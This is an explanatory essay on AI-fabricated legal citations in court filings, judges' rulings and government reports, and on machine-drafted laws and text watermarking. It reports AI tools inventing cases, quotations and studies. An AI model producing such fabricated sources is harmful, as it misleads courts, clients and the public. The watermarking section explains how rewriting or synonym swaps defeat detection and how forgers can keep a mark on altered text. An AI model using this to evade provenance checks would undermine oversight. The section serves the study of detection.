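A precedent gets its authority mainly through adoption by a court with the power to settle the dispute. Lower courts must follow its ruling on the law even if they think it was wrong. Law reports and official databases publish the exact wording, and each later judge who relies on the decision makes it harder to discard, though a higher court can still overturn it. In a lawyer's written argument, a citation represents all of this with little more than the parties' names, a year, a court and a number, and busy judges often take it on trust.

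A language model can cite a court decision that does not exist, because it predicts likely words and citations are among the most regular patterns in legal writing. A model will probably get a famous case right because thousands of documents mention the case. On a narrow point of law, it may have only the usual form of a citation to work from.

In the High Court case *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a trainee barrister represented a man who wanted temporary housing from the borough. She cited five decisions against other London boroughs, none of which exists. One was *El Gendi v Camden*, supposedly High Court case number 2435 of 2020, which directly supported her argument. The real decision with that number was about whether a charity owed business rates.

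Haringey's solicitor looked for the five cases, couldn't find them and asked for copies. The barrister drafted a reply that dismissed the mistakes as "cosmetic errors". She denied using AI for research but later said that she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. The first judge to hear the matter could not tell whether AI was responsible. The High Court pointed to some evidence in the writing style, as Dionysius did with Revelation. The passage on *El Gendi* has the American spelling "emphasized", but the barrister used the English spelling in her letters.

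### Mata v. Avianca and the count since

The problem became famous with *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury. According to Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*, the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription was limited, and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned these decisions, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and filed what they presented as copies. ChatGPT had also written the copies, which contained more false citations.

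In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. The fake opinions look like forgeries because they named real judges as their authors, but ChatGPT had no plan to deceive and the lawyers had not set out to forge anything. Castel found bad faith in what the lawyers did after others questioned the opinions.

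Castel's opinion lists the harms of citing fake cases, in a passage Watkins (2025) later quoted in *Shahid v. Esaam*. The other side spends money exposing them, the client may lose arguments that real precedents would have supported, and the reputations of the judges named in the fakes may suffer. Castel also feared that someone might defy a real ruling by pretending to doubt its authenticity.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who teaches in Paris, began collecting such cases in April 2025 to find out whether they were really a problem. His database had grown to 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It excludes mere allegations, except in some cases where the suspect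 text is a judge's own, and does not try to cover fake citations unrelated to AI. Each entry is one decision, which may involve a dozen false citations, and the number of false citations that courts missed is unknown.

The database is also uneven across countries. Vaquill AI, a legal software company, reports that 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed in mid-October came from the United States. Charlotin says American court records are easier to get. Most of the cases involve people without a lawyer, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

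The number of cases rose steeply through 2025 and has since begun to fall. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first half or so of the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. Some of the latest drop may disappear as late reports come in, but a decline over three quarters is probably real. It may be weaker evidence about subtler mistakes, which courts are less likely to notice. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) found that fabricated citations were the most common type of error, and that misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent.

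Experienced lawyers still cite cases that don't exist. In November 2026 *The Guardian* reported that a senior prosecutor had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court in London, apparently after an internet search returned an AI answer. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", according to the extract in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026). A week earlier, the barrister Matthew Lee's list of British cases had reached 100, including confirmed and suspected ones (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

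### Invented sources in judges' own rulings

A false citation is only part of a lawyer's argument until a judge relies on it. In the Georgia case of *Shahid v. Esaam*, a woman asked a trial court to reopen her divorce, saying her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before announcing the case by public notice. The court refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent decisions. The husband's lawyer had cited both and apparently drafted the order for the judge to sign.

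The wife's lawyers pointed out the two fictitious cases on appeal. The husband's lawyer did not respond and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were invented or irrelevant, including an invented one that supported a request for legal fees. In June 2025 the Court of Appeals cancelled the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing and fined the husband's lawyer $2,500, the most it could.

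Appeal courts normally presume that a trial judge followed the law, and the husband argued that the appeal court could not review the judge's findings without a transcript of the hearing. The Court of Appeals held that the two nonexistent cases defeated the presumption. A signature therefore protects a court order much less than it protects an act of Congress under the 1892 rule. A court order has to give legal reasons, and anyone can check whether the sources it cites exist.

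In the summer of 2025, two American federal judges issued faulty rulings because of errors by their own staff rather than the parties' lawyers. Neals (2025), a judge in New Jersey, explained in a letter that an intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the rules of both his office and the intern's law school. Someone then published an unchecked early draft by mistake. Wingate (2025), a judge in Mississippi, wrote that a law clerk had used the search tool Perplexity to draft a temporary order in a teachers' union's case, and that the order issued was also an unchecked draft.

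The drafts had other errors besides bad citations. Neals's opinion attributed invented quotations to the defendants. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, Wingate's order named parties unrelated to the case, misquoted a statute and referred to statements by four uninvolved people. The defence lawyers found the mistakes in both cases. Neals withdrew his opinion and Wingate replaced his order within three days. Both judges removed the faulty versions from public view so that nobody would cite them, although the court offices kept copies.

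This left the judges open to criticism for hiding the evidence. Both letters answered questions from Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee. The judges reasonably worried that a withdrawn ruling left online can mislead people. But readers need the faulty text to see how a court went wrong, and a version clearly marked as withdrawn would have served both purposes.

The most far-reaching decision of 2026 was the Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026). A bank had asked an insolvency tribunal in Mumbai to start proceedings against a company that had guaranteed a loan. The tribunal agreed in 2024, citing six precedents. An appeal tribunal repeated the list in 2025 and upheld the ruling. When the case reached the Supreme Court, a lawyer for one of the company's directors pointed out for the first time that the precedents were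 fake. The bank swore that its lawyers had never cited them and that the tribunal had found them through its own research.

On 2 July 2026 the Supreme Court cancelled both rulings. It declared that a decision resting on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if the precedents had no direct bearing on the outcome. Earlier in the year an Indian High Court had been more lenient, according to Verdictum's *Supreme Court Takes Note Of Use Of Fake AI-Generated Precedents*. It recognised that a trial court had cited fake precedents and warned against the practice, but upheld the result because it was right on the merits.

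The High Court's approach has some merit. Some rules in the False Decretals survived the discovery that the texts were forged because other law supported them, and other law can support a judgment in the same way. Cancelling a correct ruling also punishes a winning party that may have done nothing wrong. Jammu and Kashmir Bank had to start again almost two years after its victory, though the Supreme Court asked the tribunal to decide within two weeks if possible. But if a judge's stated reasons are fictitious, the losing party has never had a real answer to its argument. An appeal court can work out whether the result was defensible, but it can't know whether the judge would have reached it with real precedents. The strict rule also gives judges a strong reason to check their citations.

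### Reports for governments

Readers of government reports often have no register against which to check the sources cited as evidence. In May 2025 the "Make America Healthy Again" commission, led by the US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on chronic disease in children. Reporters at the news site NOTUS found that seven of the studies it cited did not seem to exist. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, told them that she had not written the paper on teenage anxiety listed under her name. *The Washington Post* then found that some web addresses in the references contained a marker that OpenAI's tools add. The White House blamed formatting, and the government replaced the report with a corrected version, saying that its substance had not changed.

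Australia had a similar case the same year. Its employment department had paid the consulting firm Deloitte A$439,000 to review a computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers on welfare. According to the newsletter *Why do AI models hallucinate*, Deloitte's report attributed invented quotations to a Federal Court judge, Jennifer Davies, and misspelled her name. It also referred to nonexistent academic papers and to a second judge who does not exist. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors partly because the report credited one of his colleagues with a book outside her field. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed its use of an OpenAI model and refunded the final instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations still stood.

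Both governments defended their reports by saying that the conclusions did not depend on the false references. That may be true, particularly in Australia, where reviewers also examined the system itself. If so, the references only made the reports look better researched than they were. Otherwise, removing them weakens the conclusions. Readers can't tell which from a corrected list of references.

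According to the same newsletter, two other large consulting firms have since withdrawn reports. EY pulled one in May 2026 after 16 of its 27 citations were found to be fabricated, misattributed or broken, and KPMG withdrew one in June after an outside analysis could confirm only 5 of its 45. Reports like these have no opposing solicitor, such as Haringey's, who is paid to check every reference, so errors are caught only if reporters, rivals or an academic who happens to know the field notice them.

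### Penalties, certificates and cancelled rulings

Courts already had ways to punish lawyers who cite false cases. In a case that did not involve AI, an English barrister went to prison for 12 months, and lost the right to practise in 2008, for deliberately getting another person to put a fake authority before a court. The *Ayinde* judgment lists penalties including public criticism, payment of the other side's costs, referral to a regulator, and prosecution for contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison. The High Court thought that public criticism alone would rarely be enough.

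Contempt requires that the lawyer knew the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true, so carelessness doesn't qualify, which rules out many AI cases. In a second case in the same judgment, a solicitor had relied on research by his client, who was claiming £89.4 million from a Qatari bank. The research included 18 fake cases, according to New Law Journal. The court decided that the solicitor's conduct did not meet the threshold for contempt and referred him to his regulator, the law firm Burges Salmon reports. In the housing case, the first judge had ordered the barrister and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each, and referred both to regulators. The law centre had never routinely checked whether the cases barristers cited existed.

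The Supreme Court of India describes a 2026 English case in which a junior lawyer at the firm Pinsent Masons accepted a quotation from a statute that software had fabricated. When the High Court asked about it, the firm sent a misleading explanation that the software had also produced. The judge again stopped short of contempt because nobody had been deliberately dishonest.

Penalties come after someone else has had to find the mistake, and it is hard to say how well they deter. The number of cases rose sharply in 2025, even though the *Mata* fine had been widely known since 2023. But far more people were using AI by then, and there might have been even more cases without the fines. People who represent themselves have no licence to lose, though a court can dismiss their claim or order them to pay costs.

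Several American courts have therefore tried to make people check their sources before filing. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) changed the state's rules so that anyone who signs a court document, with or without a lawyer, vouches that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Signers also vouch that there are good grounds for the document, but only to the best of their knowledge. The promise about authorities has no such qualification, so an honest mistake can still bring a penalty.

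The Florida rule does not mention AI. Some of the state's local courts had required people to disclose whether they had used it, but the state Supreme Court banned those requirements as a confusing patchwork. Other courts have adopted rules specifically for AI. Connecticut's state judges require filers to independently verify AI-generated citations and evidence, and threaten penalties that could end the case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. In November 2026 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Denver, made human review mandatory for every filing that uses AI, a step that Henderson (2026) calls unprecedented in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*. A committee advising Pennsylvania's Supreme Court is also considering a verification rule, according to Couloumbis (2026), in *PA courts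 weigh AI verification rules for filers*.

Florida's approach seems better. A rule that applies only to AI works only if people know when they are using it, and the barrister in the Haringey case said she might not have known. Neals writes in his letter that ordinary legal research tools now include AI that users can't avoid. A false citation also does the same damage whether a person or AI invented it. The best argument for a rule about AI is that it warns people who have never heard of the problem, but Florida still lets its courts give that warning.

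Other remedies change how people work or limit what the AI can do. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft, and his staff print each cited case and attach it to the final version. Neals has put his ban on using AI for research in writing. In 2025, England's regulator of solicitors approved Garfield Law, a firm that uses AI to recover unpaid debts. The firm's system cannot propose case law, and named solicitors remain responsible for everything it produces.

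### What a lookup can catch

Checking whether a case exists takes seconds. Free Law Project, an American non-profit, runs a free tool that compares citations with more than 18 million in its database and flags any it can't find. Hicks, who works there, stresses that the tool cannot check whether a case supports the point it is cited for, which requires reading the case carefully.

The six precedents in the Mumbai ruling show how much someone misses by looking up a citation without reading further. The Supreme Court of India examined each one, and the last column lists what a lookup alone would have revealed.

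| Precedent cited by the tribunal | What the Supreme Court found | Result of a lookup |
|---|---|---|
| State Bank of India v. Shree Ram Urban Infrastructure | The citation belongs to a case between other parties, which lacks the quoted paragraph | A case with the wrong name |
| Everest Kento Cylinders v. Union of India | Real citation, invented paragraph | A match |
| ICICI Bank v. Urban Infrastructure Real Estate | No such citation | No match |
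| V.S. Dempo v. Reliance Communications | No such citation | No match |
| Canara Bank v. N.G. Subbaraya Setty | Real citation, invented paragraph | A match |
| Sarbjit Singh v. Union Bank of India | No such citation | No match |

Looking up the six cited cases would have shown that four did not exist, which was enough to cast doubt on the ruling. If the tribunal had cited only the other two, a clerk who checked that each case existed would have approved the ruling. Searching the two judgments for the quoted words would have exposed the problem, because the quoted paragraphs appear in neither.

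Neither search catches a false paraphrase of a real source. The barrister in the Haringey case wrote that the Housing Act requires councils to house people while they review a decision, but the real section she cited says only that a council "may" do so. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026), after invented quotations were discovered in a Delaware case from November 2026, a lawyer deleted the quotation marks but left the false statements of law in place. The edited brief would have passed a search for false quotations.

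Software that retrieves real documents before it answers still invents material, but less often. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which specialised legal research tools gave false information 17 to 33 per cent of the time. Models have improved since, but Hicks cites newer tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on overturned decisions, conceded points unnecessarily or left out strong arguments. Commercial services that track later rulings can catch an overturned precedent, but Hicks recommends relying on a lawyer who knows the client and the case to catch a needless concession.

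A model can also compare a cited judgment with the claim about it and flag a mismatch. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker, and the citation tools that Neals and Wingate use already include AI. Both judges say their clerks verify the tools' results.

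## Laws and regulations drafted by machine

A statute drafted by a machine is much harder to attack than a judgment that relies on invented cases. A judge has to give reasons, so an invented precedent can undo a ruling. American legislatures usually don't have to give reasons, and a court will uphold an ordinary economic statute if it can think of any rational purpose for it.

### Porto Alegre's water meters

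In June 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, used a 289-character prompt to ask ChatGPT for a bill to stop the city's water department from charging property owners to replace stolen meters. The program produced eight articles and an explanatory statement. According to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024), Rosário did not reveal the text's origin until the mayor had signed it.

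Porto Alegre's city council, the Câmara Municipal, has published a record of the drafting. Rosário's office submitted ChatGPT's text unaltered on 7 June. The explanatory statement broke off mid-sentence because the model had reached a length limit, and nobody in his office noticed until the council's drafting section pointed it out. ChatGPT then wrote a shorter statement. On 23 June the drafting section reported that it had corrected the spelling and brought the bill into line with good drafting practice. The council passed the bill unanimously in October, and the mayor signed it on 23 November.

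The enacted text of Prefeitura Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Lei Complementar Nº 993* (2023) shows that Rosário did not put the bill to a vote exactly as ChatGPT had written it, contrary to a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished.

| Point | ChatGPT's draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A new law of eight articles | One article added to a law of 1987 |
| Who benefits | The property's owner | The user of the water service |
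| What the department pays | Replacing the stolen meter | Installing and maintaining the new one |
| Deadline | 30 days from the report of the theft | The same |
| If the department is late | No bills for the time the meter is missing | No charge for periods without a reading |
| Negligent customers | The department may charge them | The department may charge only them |
| Further rules | The department may make them | Dropped |

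The drafting section revised nearly every sentence, mostly lightly, but a few changes affect the law's meaning. Replacing "owner" with "user", for example, presumably extends the law to tenants. Rosário had not asked ChatGPT for the 30-day deadline or the waiver of bills, and told the Journal that the idea had never occurred to him. The law is a borderline case of an AI-authored text, because people reworked the wording but took most of the provisions from the model.

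Some councillors felt cheated. João Bosco Vaz called for the council to revoke the law. Hamilton Sossmeier, the council's president, called it a "dangerous precedent", though he accepted that nothing forbade it. Rosário told the Associated Press that the bill would not have reached a vote if he had disclosed its origin. The critics objected to the secrecy and to what might follow with more complex laws, but neither Vaz nor Sossmeier pointed to anything wrong with the rule about meters.

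### What a vote cures

Rosário argued in his defence that councillors often copy the wording of a similar law from another city, and that ChatGPT does the same in its own way. Legislators do borrow a great deal. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) notes that staff often write American bills, and that legislators adopt lobbyists' proposals wholesale or with few changes. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group, circulates model bills for state legislators to introduce.

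Laws drafted by machine bind people as much as any others because the legislature holds the power to make law and exercises it by voting. In federal courts, the 1892 tariff case *Marshall Field & Co. v. Clark* protects them further. It held that the records of Congress can't be used to challenge a signed act, so a chatbot transcript showing who drafted the act hardly could be.

A vote does not fix every problem with a machine-drafted law, as a case in Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people, shows. For Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), Steven Hsieh obtained the ChatGPT history of Kingsland's city manager, Lee Spell. In December 2025 Spell told ChatGPT to turn data centre regulations proposed by another Georgia county into an ordinance for Kingsland. It produced a draft in under a minute. Less than three months later the council passed the ordinance 3–0, and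 one member praised whoever had put it together.

Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance that refers to a zoning district the city reportedly doesn't have (Downing, 2026, *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*). The city's water superintendent did not recognise one of its water fees and called another a mistake. *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Spell also failed to hold the public hearing that state law requires for zoning decisions. When residents complained, Spell asked ChatGPT to reword an email "without sound like we broke the law". The council later rescinded the ordinance.

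The missing hearing was a procedural fault that would have been just as serious if an experienced lawyer had written the text. The water fees were a fault in the content, which a careless person adapting another county's rules might also have introduced. Enactment did not correct the fees, and it gave them the force of law until the council changed its mind.

### The Emirati plan

On 14 April 2025 the Cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office. According to the Dubai Media Office, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, said the office would bring all federal and local laws together and use AI to connect them with court rulings, government procedures and public services. The government hopes to shorten the legislative process by up to 70 per cent (Dubai Eye 103.8, 2025). *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025), a summary by the law firm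 Akin, explains that the system would track how laws affect society and suggest changes.

Rosário knew what he wanted before he opened ChatGPT, but the Emirati system would suggest which laws to change and so help set the agenda. Its suggestions would depend on which effects it measured and how improvement was defined. The country's rulers and ministers would still issue the laws, so the formal source of authority would stay the same.

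The following month the Cabinet's secretariat briefed more than 120 officials (UAE General Secretariat of the Cabinet, *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem*, 2025). In October *Smart Legislation with Human Oversight* (Al Ahdal, 2025), by a lawyer in Dubai, described a cycle in which the system recommends periodic updates under human oversight. These accounts describe a plan, so there is no draft to compare with an enacted text, as there is for Porto Alegre. The officials who run the system will probably also be its main check, because the Federal National Council, which debates federal bills, is an advisory body.

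### Regulations need reasons

In January 2026 ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. More than 100 employees had watched a demonstration the month before. The presenter said that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and produced a document that resembled a proposed rule but seemed to lack the text of the rule. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted drafts ready for White House review within 30 days and told a meeting, "We want good enough." The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

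A signature protects a regulation from legal challenge less than it protects a statute. A federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments, answer the significant ones and explain its final decision in a preamble. Anyone the rule harms can sue, and a court must set it aside if the agency acted arbitrarily. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943) the Supreme Court held that judges must assess an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time, not by ones its lawyers think of later. In 1983 the Court found it arbitrary for the Transportation Department to drop a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts without explaining why it didn't simply require airbags.

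Courts look to a rule's preamble for the agency's reasons, but the presenter at the Gemini demonstration described most of what goes into preambles as "word salad", according to one employee. A language model can write a plausible justification for almost any rule, including one that officials chose for a different reason or for none. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected an official explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was contrived.

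Defenders of machine drafting can answer that staff lawyers have always written preambles for decisions their superiors had made, and that an official who signs a preamble adopts its reasons. This is a good answer if the official considered those reasons and would have changed the rule had they turned out to be bad, but not if nobody weighed them. The same applies to public comments, which agencies already use AI to categorise. If a model also summarised the comments and drafted the replies, commenters would get answers to objections that no official had thought about.

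Proving this would be difficult. Courts generally presume that officials did their jobs properly and won't question them about how they reached a decision without strong evidence of bad faith. A chatbot's history could supply such evidence, but some governments refused Hsieh's requests for transcripts, claiming legal privilege. A court would more easily notice faults in the finished document, such as an alternative that nobody had discussed or, as in the health commission's report on children, a study that doesn't exist. The department's plan can come before a judge only after the department issues a final rule and someone sues.

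Speed also makes these faults more likely. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since President Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, told ProPublica that trying the tools made sense, but with a lot of scepticism.

### Whose intention counts

Many judges interpret unclear statutes by asking what the legislators intended. One objection to machine drafting is that this question has no answer if no legislator chose the words.

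Suppose Porto Alegre's water department replaces a stolen meter after 40 days, ten days late. The law forbids the department to charge for "periods" without a reading if it misses the deadline. Read literally, this gives the customer 40 days of free water, but if the clause is only meant to penalise delay, ten days seems more sensible. A judge who asks the law's sponsor what he intended will learn that he never considered the question. The judge might then turn to the explanatory statement, which ChatGPT also wrote, but it says only that the owner should not have to pay "during this period".

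Machine drafting would not trouble textualist judges, who ask how a reasonable reader would understand the enacted words. To them, the drafter's private intentions don't matter, whether the drafter is a councillor or a computer program. People who do care about intention can turn to Joseph Raz, who thought that legislators need only intend to enact the text before them, with the meaning their legal culture would normally give it. A councillor can have that intention when voting for a bill drafted by ChatGPT, just as when voting for one drafted by a lobbyist.

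The objection applies more strongly to the material around a statute than to its words. When legislators copy a law from another state, American courts often presume that they also adopted the settled reading of that state's courts. Text that a model blends from many sources has no parent law to consult. According to ChatGPT's explanatory statement for the Porto Alegre water-meter law, the water department is responsible for keeping meters safe. The council's legal office found in *Parecer Prévio Nº 713/23* (Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre, 2023) that the customer is normally responsible, though a law could transfer that responsibility. The drafting section had left the statement unchanged. A judge could reasonably give such a statement little weight and rely on the committee reports and debates, if those came from people.

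### More drafts than readers

The other objection is that legislators and their lawyers will stop reading properly as drafts multiply. Lawyers in the US House of Representatives' drafting office already report a version of this problem. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, summarises a Politico investigation in which someone who had advised the office said that repairing an AI draft takes longer than writing the bill from scratch. Whoever typed the prompt saves time by making more work for the office.

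The office was already busy before this, preparing 30,494 bills in the Congress of 2023 and 2024, nearly three times as many as members introduced. It has hired many more lawyers, but their average experience has fallen by 22 per cent since the Congress of 2019 and 2020. Requests for legislation were 72 per cent higher in 2025 than two years earlier, according to Gizmodo, but that figure covers all requests and doesn't show how much of the growth AI caused. Congress also has fewer experts elsewhere. Noveck (2025) told a House committee that committee staffs are about 40 per cent smaller than in 1980.

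Even if machines produce many more drafts, the number of new laws may not rise much, because few drafts are enacted. In 2023 and 2024, members introduced only about a third as many bills as the office prepared, and Congress enacted fewer than 300 laws. Legislators can also use AI to check texts. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is creeping into American lawmaking* (2026) describes a representative in South Dakota who has a chatbot test bills against the constitution, and one in Vermont who uses AI to check lobbyists' claims during hearings.

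The first reply works for Congress but not for a small council that passes most of what its manager submits. In Kingsland, ChatGPT wrote an anti-discrimination policy from a single prompt, and the policy passed four days later with only the contact details changed, according to AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026). Spell said every ordinance receives human review. The second reply depends on the checker catching mistakes the drafter missed, which is less likely if both are the same model. Porto Alegre's review worked better because specialists who had not written the bill went through it line by line, even though they didn't know a chatbot had drafted it.

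The European Parliament is trying to protect that kind of review. Its staff are finding AI-written amendments, some of which refer to laws that do not exist. In one case legal experts needed two days to show that an AI tool had given a member wrong advice, according to Kitson (2026), in *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*. In November 2026 the Parliament's administration was preparing guidelines that call for being open about AI use, checking its output thoroughly, and keeping confidential documents off public platforms. Staff have had to disclose their use of AI since 2024, but elected members do not have to do so for speeches or amendments. Binding members may require changing the Parliament's rules of procedure.

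A proposed constitutional amendment in California would go much further, invalidating any law in which AI had replaced human decision-making. Maggy Krell, a member of the State Assembly, planned to introduce it on 7 December 2026. Two-thirds of each house and then the voters would have to approve it. Legislators could still use AI for research and analysis. NPR reports that Krell did not explain how anyone would determine that a machine had made the decision. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, warned that such a ban needs to specify precisely what it forbids and who it applies to.

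The amendment would make courts ask the question that the 1892 rule keeps out of federal cases. Anyone who disliked a law could demand the sponsor's chat history, and a court might strike down a sound law, passed by a large majority, because of how someone prepared the first draft. A duty to disclose AI drafting before the vote would carry less risk, since a legislature could discipline a member who broke the rule and leave the law in force. With such a duty, Porto Alegre's councillors would also have known that AI had drafted the law they were voting on.

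## What watermarks, signed metadata and AI detectors can prove

A duty to disclose AI drafting relies on legislators telling the truth. Porto Alegre's councillors learned that AI had drafted their water-meter law only because Ramiro Rosário told them. Technical evidence could reduce this reliance on disclosure. A *watermark* is a statistical pattern that a model leaves in its word choices so that a detector can recognise its output. *Content credentials* are signed metadata, attached to a file, that record who made or changed it and with what tool. An *AI detector* judges from the writing itself, without a deliberate mark to look for.

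### Counting green words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before it picks each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The watermark in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) changes those scores slightly.

1. A random number generator, which takes the preceding text as its starting point, splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list holds a fixed share of the tokens, γ.
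2. The software adds a small bonus to the score of every green token.
3. The model picks a token as usual. A red token can still win, but green ones win more often than they otherwise would.
4. The software draws up new lists for the next token and starts again.

Someone who can run the same generator can rebuild every list afterwards and count the green tokens. People who don't know the lists will use green tokens about as often as chance predicts, so a large surplus suggests that the model wrote the text. The detector measures the surplus with a *z*-score:

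z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here *g* is the number of green tokens and *T* is the length of the text in tokens. The top line is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected by chance, and the bottom line is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. If a text has 200 tokens and a quarter of the vocabulary is green each time, we would expect 50 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. If the detector counts 100, that is 50 more than expected, or about 8.2 standard deviations. A common threshold is 4 standard deviations, which in theory gives about three false alarms in 100,000 unmarked texts.

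| Text | Tokens (T) | Green tokens (g) | Expected by chance | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked, with free choice of words | 200 | 100 | 50 | 8.2 |
| Marked, but short | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2.6 |
| Marked, but formulaic | 200 | 60 | 50 | 1.6 |
| Written by a person | 200 | 52 | 50 | 0.3 |

Half the tokens are green in both the short text and the long one, but ten green tokens out of 20 could be luck. At that rate, a text needs 48 tokens to reach the threshold. Formulaic text is even harder to detect because the model has few choices for the bonus to influence. If only 30 per cent of the tokens are green, the text needs 1,200.

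When a model quotes a verse of the Quran or a section of a statute, the kinds of text whose authority is usually at stake, it has only one correct choice for each word, so the quotation will carry almost no watermark. The model's own commentary on the verse will carry more.

The *z*-score is also only an approximation, and *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that in practice it produces more false alarms than expected. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) still uses the formula to score the output of AI agents that handle both images and text.

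### The watermarks now in use

The best-known system in use is SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind developed and Google applies to its Gemini models. According to Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text*, it uses a pseudo-random function to steer the choice of words. The system draws several candidates according to the model's own probabilities, then picks one through a kind of knockout tournament that uses a secret key and the last few tokens, rather than favouring a green list. Averaged over many keys, each word comes up as often as it would without the watermark, so the text should read no differently. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves still seem random to the players, but someone who knows where in pi the game started can recognise the sequence.

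Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text. OpenAI announced its own, textGrain, on 5 October 2026, and Xiang Li, first author of its technical paper, explained the idea to Fan Xiaoli of *China Science Daily* (2026). Suppose a model is equally likely to call the weather warm or cold. With half of the possible keys, the watermark makes "warm" 70 per cent likely, and with the other half, 30 per cent. Averaged over all the keys, the two words are still equally likely, but anyone who has the key knows which word the watermark favoured at each choice.

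OpenAI published figures showing that its detector, when set to flag 1 per cent of unmarked texts by mistake, found the watermark in about 80 per cent of 200-token psychology passages and about 95 per cent of 400-token ones, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Detection was substantially worse for mathematics. Fan reports that replacing 10 per cent of the words in a 400-token text with synonyms reduced detection from 92 per cent to 66 per cent, and replacing 25 per cent reduced it to 17 per cent. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December, reports 91 to 95 per cent detection with ten times fewer false alarms, but on different test texts.

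Rewriting and translation damage the watermark more than swapping in synonyms does, because they replace most of the words. The Next Web (2026) observes that asking a second model to rewrite the text will probably remove the signal, so the watermark mostly catches people who weren't trying to hide anything. Anthropic agrees that a complete rewrite removes it, but thinks it arguable whether the result is still AI-generated. That may be arguable for the wording if a person did the rewriting, but if another model did, the text is as machine-written as before.

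A positive result for Claude's watermark also doesn't prove that the text originated with Claude. The watermark can't distinguish a text that Claude wrote from one that it heavily edited. Claude's translations carry the mark too, because Claude chose every word, so its faithful translation of an old sutra would test positive. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to tidy up their own drafts could end up with marked press releases. Anthropic replies that light proofreading leaves too few of Claude's words to register.

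*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, identifies forgery as the main danger of watermarks that survive editing, because someone can alter a marked text and leave the company's mark on the result. In the 200-token text with 100 green tokens, a forger could change a single word, say "forbidden" to "allowed". If each list depends only on the token before, this can affect the colour of at most two tokens, the new one and the one after it. The count falls to 98 at worst and *z* to 7.8, so the detector would still confidently attribute the altered ruling to the model.

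Only people with the key can run these tests reliably. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried a published method that looks for the pattern without the key, using carefully designed prompts. In ten set-ups it never found a watermark in a Claude model that Anthropic says has one, although it did detect one that he had put on a small open model. A redesigned test found a clear shift in Claude Fable's word choices, but the result was inconclusive under the rules he had fixed in advance, because the model had refused 44 per cent of the requests, unevenly across the conditions.

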